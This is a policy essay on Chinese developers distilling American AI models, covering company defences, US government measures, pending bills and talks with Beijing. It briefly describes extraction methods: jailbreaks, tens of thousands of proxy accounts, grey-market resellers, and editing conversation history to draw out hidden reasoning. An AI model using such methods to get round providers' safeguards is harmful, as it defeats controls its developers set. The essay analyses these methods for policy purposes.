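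| Case | The danger ends when the first country finishes | The other country carries on to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months to do safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Both countries pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

The levels come from a deliberately pessimistic scenario and aren't forecasts, but the difference between the columns is large in every row. In the first column, more time for the leader is very valuable. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, which Gan uses to represent chip restrictions, lets the leader pause six weeks longer and lowers the risk from 29% to 24%. In the second column, the leader's careful year changes little, because the follower then builds the same thing with less safety research.

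## Can policy make American capabilities costlier to copy?

In the steady-gap model, halving the speed at which a follower copies lengthens its lag from six months to 12, while halving its compute adds only about one month. Those estimates make copying look like the better target for policy. By early December 2026, the American companies themselves had imposed most of the measures that directly restricted copying. The government had made accusations, given advice and offered help, and Congress was working on bills.

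### Guarding a model's answers

American AI companies limit the countries they serve. Chinese developers get around these limits through a grey market of resellers, according to *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, a September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI. Stricter identity checks, such as proof of a registered business, would make each account harder to get, but they would also put off honest customers, particularly students and small companies abroad.

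A company can instead monitor customers' use of its model for signs of bulk extraction, but extraction resembles heavy ordinary use. According to The Next Web, Anthropic traced the 16 million exchanges it reported in February to 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is about 700 exchanges per account, which a programmer with a coding agent could plausibly reach in normal work. A single company's traffic can also include both extraction and ordinary use. According to the agencies, MiniMax trained on Claude's outputs and used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its everyday software work.

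Extractors are also rare, so even a low false alarm rate can flag far more honest customers than extractors. If 1,000 of a company's million accounts are extracting and its detector catches 90% of them, it finds 900 extractors. It will flag more honest customers than that if its false alarm rate is above about 0.09%.

| Honest accounts wrongly flagged | Extractors flagged | Honest customers flagged | Honest share of all flagged accounts |
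|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 92% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 53% |
| 0.01% | 900 | 100 | 10% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a company might hesitate to ban every account it suspects. The agencies recommend altering the answers that suspected extractors get to make them less useful for training. An extractor that loses its account knows it has to find another, but one that gets slightly worse answers may not notice for some time. Honest customers who are wrongly suspected won't notice either, and they will have no ban to appeal.

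Developers can hide a model's reasoning from every customer, so they don't need to identify anyone. OpenAI did this with o1 in 2024, although in the small experiments described earlier, even summaries of the reasoning helped a student model considerably. Anthropic added further protections in October 2026. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), one of them stops users from editing a conversation's history, which had been a way to draw out reasoning. Hiding the reasoning also prevents academics from studying it.

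As of the summer of 2026, these defences did not seem to be stopping much. Anthropic exposed three campaigns in February. Two months later, another began, which Anthropic attributes to Alibaba and which was larger than those three combined. If Anthropic's count is right, it averaged 640,000 exchanges a day for 45 days.

Blocking most of a campaign may not be enough, either. If Anthropic had blocked 90% of that one, Alibaba would still have collected about 2.9 million exchanges, or 29 to 72 billion tokens by the earlier estimate of tokens per exchange. The entire fine-tuning set of the open model Olmo 3 is smaller, at 20 billion tokens.

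Defences that only make extraction more expensive will hurt start-ups much more than large companies. At $10 per million tokens, the Alibaba exchanges would have cost $3 million to $7 million. Even ten times that would be a tiny sum for a company that plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years. But at $100 per million tokens, MiniMax's alleged campaign would have cost it $13 million to $33 million, a real burden equal to 9% to 23% of its yearly spending on R&D compute.

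### Warnings between companies

A developer that spreads its requests over several American companies looks less suspicious to each of them. If the companies share information, they can recognise the same network of accounts, which catches more extractors and lowers the false alarm rate. In the example above, cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% reduces the share of flagged accounts that are honest from 92% to about half.

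Anthropic, OpenAI and Google exchange some information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. But in April 2026 they were sharing little about distillation because they weren't sure what antitrust law allows competitors to tell each other, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). The article was written by someone at the Law Reform Institute, which has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for guidance. The two agencies issued a similar statement on sharing cybersecurity information in 2014, and Congress passed an antitrust exemption for it a year later. *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* argues that narrow sharing about distillation would probably survive a court challenge even now, but that cautious company lawyers will slow it down until someone in authority confirms that it is legal.

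Sharing matters more if followers switch from one teacher model to another. Moonshot began distilling models from Google and Meta as OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). When one company blocks a follower, the follower therefore loses only the difference between that company's model and the next best one it can still use. If the two are similarly capable, the company spends money on a defence that hardly slows the follower. Each company also has a reason to let others go first, because it pays for its own defences while its rivals share the benefit.

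### Holding back the model

A leader that sells no access to its model gives followers no outputs to train on. A company needs no law to withhold access, or to limit it to customers it knows well enough to trust with the outputs. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, though preventing distillation was not its stated reason, and nobody has measured how much the restriction slowed followers.

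The case of Kimi K3 suggests a short delay achieves little. The three agencies allege that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and K3 in mid-July, so if the allegation is true, Moonshot needed only a few weeks of access. A delay of a month or two would have kept Fable's answers out of K3, but Moonshot could then have used them for K3.1.

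Keeping a model inside the company permanently would prevent this, but the company would lose the revenue that pays for its next model. Developers who can't buy the best American model may also choose a downloadable Chinese one, as Airbnb and Harvey did for other reasons. That would give the follower more users and a better reputation.

Restrictions also hurt American academics and open-model developers. Restricted access keeps most of them from testing the strongest models, and terms of service that forbid training a competing system apply to American universities as well as Chinese companies.

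Making American capabilities hard to copy conflicts with another aim of American policy. Zhou reports that the emerging response also includes strengthening American open-weight models, so that fewer people depend on Chinese ones. But open-weight models are the easiest kind to distill. A follower can run one privately, with no account to detect, and can use all of its output probabilities, which closed services don't reveal. The agencies' list of models that Moonshot distilled includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published. Both goals are reasonable, but a single model can't serve both. The sensible compromise may be to publish models that are good enough to compete with Chinese ones but well behind the frontier.

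### Protecting methods, weights and staff knowledge

Companies already publish much less than they did in the GPT-3 years, and DeepSeek's quick response to o1 suggests that this does little to slow skilled followers. Publishing less does clearly hurt everyone outside the largest companies. Meta and EleutherAI relied on OpenAI's published settings when they copied GPT-3, but a university group today has no equivalent for the best models.

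The case for secrecy is stronger for model weights. A thief who takes the weights gets the complete model without any training, though not the knowledge needed to build its successor, whereas distillation transfers only part of a model's ability and still requires the follower to do its own training. Securing weights also becomes more important as other defences improve, because a developer that can no longer buy a model's answers has more reason to steal the model.

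In June 2026, President Trump gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to develop partnerships to help "willing" companies secure their most advanced technology, including against distillation (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The help may include intelligence about threats, joint security research, the vetting of employees, and better physical and computer security at data centres. The memorandum is in force, but companies don't have to take part, and it sets no minimum standard for those that refuse.

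Limiting staff movement is difficult both legally and practically. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, doesn't enforce most agreements that forbid employees to join a competitor. Trade-secret law still applies to what they take with them, but the cases against Linwei Ding and OpenAI showed that it can be hard to prove more than the taking of files. Vetting could keep out a spy, but it can't remove what an engineer remembers about failed experiments. If it discouraged foreign researchers from working in the United States, some of that talent would go to the followers. Most Chinese AI researchers who join American institutions now stay there, so the leaders could lose a lot of talent.

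### What Washington has done

The White House first set out a policy on 23 April 2026, in a memorandum that Michael Kratsios addressed to the heads of government departments. Kratsios wrote that foreign entities, mostly based in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, using tens of thousands of proxy accounts and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions), as Asia Times quotes. The administration committed itself to four things:

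1. It will tell American AI companies who is attempting distillation and how.
2. It will help the companies coordinate their defences with each other.
3. It will work with them on good practice for detecting and countering extraction.
4. It will "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable.

Only the fourth item could hurt a Chinese developer, and it is only a promise to consider action. *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a Washington think tank, criticized the memorandum for naming no legal powers, having no enforcement plan, and not connecting distillation with chips. Kratsios did acknowledge that distillation has legitimate uses, including in developing open-weight models.

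The accusations in the September advisory were more detailed and went further. The NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun. The agencies wrote that distillation was the "critical core" of these companies' development and that the Chinese government probably knew about it.

The public evidence doesn't support so strong a claim, and parts of the advisory are hard to reconcile with known dates. The agencies list models they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. The list includes Claude 3.7, which came out a month after R1, and GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. The agencies may have had later versions of V3 and R1 in mind, but GPT-5 would still fall outside the period they give. They may well have secret evidence for the central claim, but they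 published no estimate of how much compute or time any company saved. Even Just Security, which favours sanctions, wrote in the spring that the public record didn't yet show how central distillation was to any particular developer.

Congress has a bill that would require such an assessment. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act left the House Foreign Affairs Committee by 43 votes to none in April. It would work in stages:

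1. Within 180 days, the Commerce Department identifies which foreign companies have extracted capabilities from American models, and who supplied them with fraudulent accounts.
2. The government publishes a list of them and reports to Congress 30 days later, with yearly updates for three years.
3. A committee of officials votes on whether to add each company to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that Americans may supply only with a licence.
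4. The president may also freeze a company's American property and forbid Americans to deal with it, under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

The last step is deliberately optional. Just Security argues that a threat the president can withdraw gives Chinese companies a reason to stop, while an automatic penalty leaves nothing to negotiate. Sceptics reply that the United States has often failed to carry out threats over Chinese theft of intellectual property.

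The timetable is slow for this industry. If the bill became law at the start of 2027, the assessment would be due at the end of June. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, so officials could be assessing a model Moonshot had already replaced. IAPS wants more frequent assessments over a longer period, an inquiry into the legal barriers to sharing warnings, and a ban on federal agencies using models from the companies identified. The ban would reduce what a successful copy can earn, though it wouldn't make copying harder.

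Supporters hoped to attach the distillation bill to the annual defence bill. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The distillation bill still wasn't law a month later, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged Congress to pass it.

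A second House bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have the standards agency NIST write voluntary guidance against distillation by organisations from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing around open models, according to Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*. Its Republican sponsor, Pat Harrigan, told Johnson that rivals can stay six to 12 months behind for "5 to 10% of the spend" and then overtake the United States if its AI market falters. If Harrigan means that distillation alone saves that much, the copying gain would be 10 to 20, whereas the forecast by DeepSeek's researchers implied a gain from distillation of 1.9 to 3.5.

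| Measure | Who is behind it | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, hidden reasoning, account bans | Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies | Voluntary, based on terms of service |
| Memorandum of 23 April | White House | Policy for federal agencies, with no penalties |
| NSPM-11 | President Trump | In force since June, voluntary for companies |
| September advisory | NSA, CISA and FBI | Advice only |
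| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | House Foreign Affairs Committee | Approved in committee, not law by mid-November |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Harrigan and the Democrat George Whitesides | Bill announced in October |
| Entity List sanctions for distillation | Proposed by Just Security and IAPS | None by mid-October |

The Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies in South-East Asia to the Entity List in November. It cited the risk that they would divert advanced chips, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), so these listings are part of the chip controls.

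Listing a Chinese AI developer would add little to existing chip controls, since exporters already need a licence to supply it with advanced chips. It would have more effect on American cloud companies and resellers, which would have to screen their customers for links to the developer. Freezing orders would go further. They could disrupt payments and hosting, and American firms such as Cursor that have built products on Chinese open-weight models would face hard questions. Sanctions on named companies also can't easily contain a capability that has already spread. Once one Chinese developer has trained a model on Claude's answers and published its weights, others can learn from that model without using Claude.

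Lawsuits are an uncertain alternative. Breaking a company's terms of service is a breach of contract, but a judgment is worth little if the defendant has few assets in the United States. It is also unclear whether answers that a company sells to the public can be trade secrets. IAPS suggests that Congress settle the question by deeming the companies on the list to have taken part in trade-secret theft, which would allow sanctions under a 2022 law. American developers would have to argue their side carefully, because media organisations and artists are suing them for training on other people's work without permission. In July, Johnson (2026) called the question of who owns the data in AI systems "fraught" in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*.

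### The exchange with Beijing

The day after the April memorandum, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing. The Chinese government calls the accusations groundless. After Kratsios accused Moonshot in July, the state newspaper China Daily responded with *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026), extending the dispute to possible sanctions. The companies have said little publicly. Z.ai, for example, did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the effect of American safeguards on its next model.

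Ministers from the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation group, which includes both countries, met in Chengdu on 23 July, just after the accusation against Moonshot, and adopted a statement on digital technology and AI. *APEC ministerial meeting adopts Chengdu Statement on digital technologies, AI* (2026), a report on the outcome by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, covers computing infrastructure, the modernisation of traditional industries and help for small businesses, but does not mention distillation.

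The US and China held their first dialogue on AI under their trade consultations in September (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, and the two sides kept chip controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi then agreed to continue the dialogue, with the next exchange due by November (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Before the November summit in Shenzhen, Bessent described its aims as avoiding misunderstandings, comparing ways to test advanced models before release and keeping humans in command of the technology (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

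The American and Chinese governments seem to be discussing shared dangers in one set of talks and trading accusations about copying outside them. An agreement on distillation would be hard to reach. Beijing promotes the technique at home as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, and the United States has kept access to advanced processors, the most valuable thing it could offer, out of the negotiations. Inspectors would also need to see a company's training data to check that it had stopped distilling, and no leading developer in either country shows its training data to outsiders.

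### Has the crackdown slowed anyone?

The best evidence comes from November 2026, about two months after Anthropic and OpenAI began to police distillation much more aggressively. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but missed the date. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason, in a report carried by The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai had still hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the same person said that the new limits on overseas computing could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

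If this account is accurate, the safeguards contributed to a delay of about a month, and the chip rule may add several more. But the account comes from one anonymous source and covers only one model. The delay may also have technical causes, since large training runs often fall behind schedule and GLM-5.5, at around 3 trillion parameters, is about four times the size of Z.ai's previous models. A company that is late also has an incentive to blame US policy.

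Z.ai still had something to sell, because it released GLM-5.4 in the same week. The model is built on an existing one with 750 billion parameters, and Z.ai says a new design lets it match models three to four times larger. If independent tests confirm this, the crackdown may have pushed Z.ai to make its models more efficient as well as slowing it down.

Moonshot's expectations concern chips more than copying. It usually takes six months between major releases and expects to take 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the two clampdowns as a sudden threat to methods that Chinese developers have long relied on. These reports are consistent with the DeepSeek researchers' forecast that the lag could reach nine months without distillation. But these are all companies' fears or expectations, and nobody can yet show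 a longer lag in the models themselves.

### Is copying easier to stop than chip smuggling?

Nathan Lambert thinks distillation is harder to restrict than chips, while tilmanr and Schaeffer single it out as perhaps the easiest channel to close. Both views have some merit. Chips are physical objects made in a few factories, and someone who wants 10,000 of them has to buy, move, house and power them. A model's answers are text that a reseller can pass on at no cost, and DeepSeek needed only 800,000 examples to turn Qwen models into capable reasoners.

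Smuggling and the rental of chips abroad have already weakened the chip controls. Distilling the best closed models requires access to them, which a handful of American companies control. Those companies can change their defences within days, without waiting for Congress or a foreign customs service. They also have a commercial reason to act, because a company that distils their models is a future competitor and pays them very little. Chip sellers lack that reason. Nvidia, for example, makes money from each chip it sells to China.

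The disagreement shrinks when small-scale and large-scale copying are considered separately. Companies probably can't stop a determined rival from collecting a few billion tokens, which is enough to teach a model a narrow skill such as competition mathematics. They have a better chance of stopping one from collecting hundreds of billions of tokens from their newest models, as MiniMax and Alibaba allegedly sought to do for long programming tasks. Even then, they would have to be very thorough, as the 90% example shows. Defences might therefore slow followers most in agentic skills, which are also what customers pay most for.

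### Why the two kinds of control may reinforce each other

Anthropic has asked for both. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company called for tighter chip controls, arguing that Chinese rivals were closing the gap through unauthorised distillation. Anthropic gains commercially from controls on its competitors, but the merits of its argument don't depend on its motives.

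A follower needs chips to make use of copied answers. IAPS argues that access to advanced chips lets a developer collect more answers and then build and run competing models. It also argues that renting chips abroad frees up the developer's own chips at home for other work. Fine-tuning on the answers takes little compute, but the rest of the training takes a great deal.

A follower that loses access to a rival's answers also needs more chips to replace them. Suppose it wants 100 billion tokens of good worked examples and generates them with its own model, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, producing the text takes 7.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, a trivial amount. If the model is weak at the task and only one attempt in 50 is good enough to keep, it takes 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, about 9% of the compute behind R1. A developer with plenty of chips can spare that compute,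 but one that is short of chips has to take it from experiments or from serving customers. For tasks that its model never solves, it has to pay human experts instead.

The steady-gap model gives a rough estimate of the combined effect. Starting from a six-month gap, halving the follower's compute adds 1.2 months and halving the speed of copying adds six. Doing both widens the gap to (1 − 0.28) / 0.05 = 14.4 months. That is an increase of 8.4 months, 1.2 more than the sum of the two separate effects, because the follower's slower research leaves it more to copy and it also copies more slowly.

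That calculation assumes the follower's behaviour won't change, but Chinese developers will adapt. If they permanently lose access to Claude's answers, they will have a strong reason to build up a domestic supply of expert-written training data, just as the chip controls gave the Chinese government a reason to support Chinese chipmakers. Data from domestic experts would cost more at first, but no American company could cut it off. A follower that learned to produce its own training data would also be doing more original research, which in the steady-gap model is the only way it can overtake the leader.
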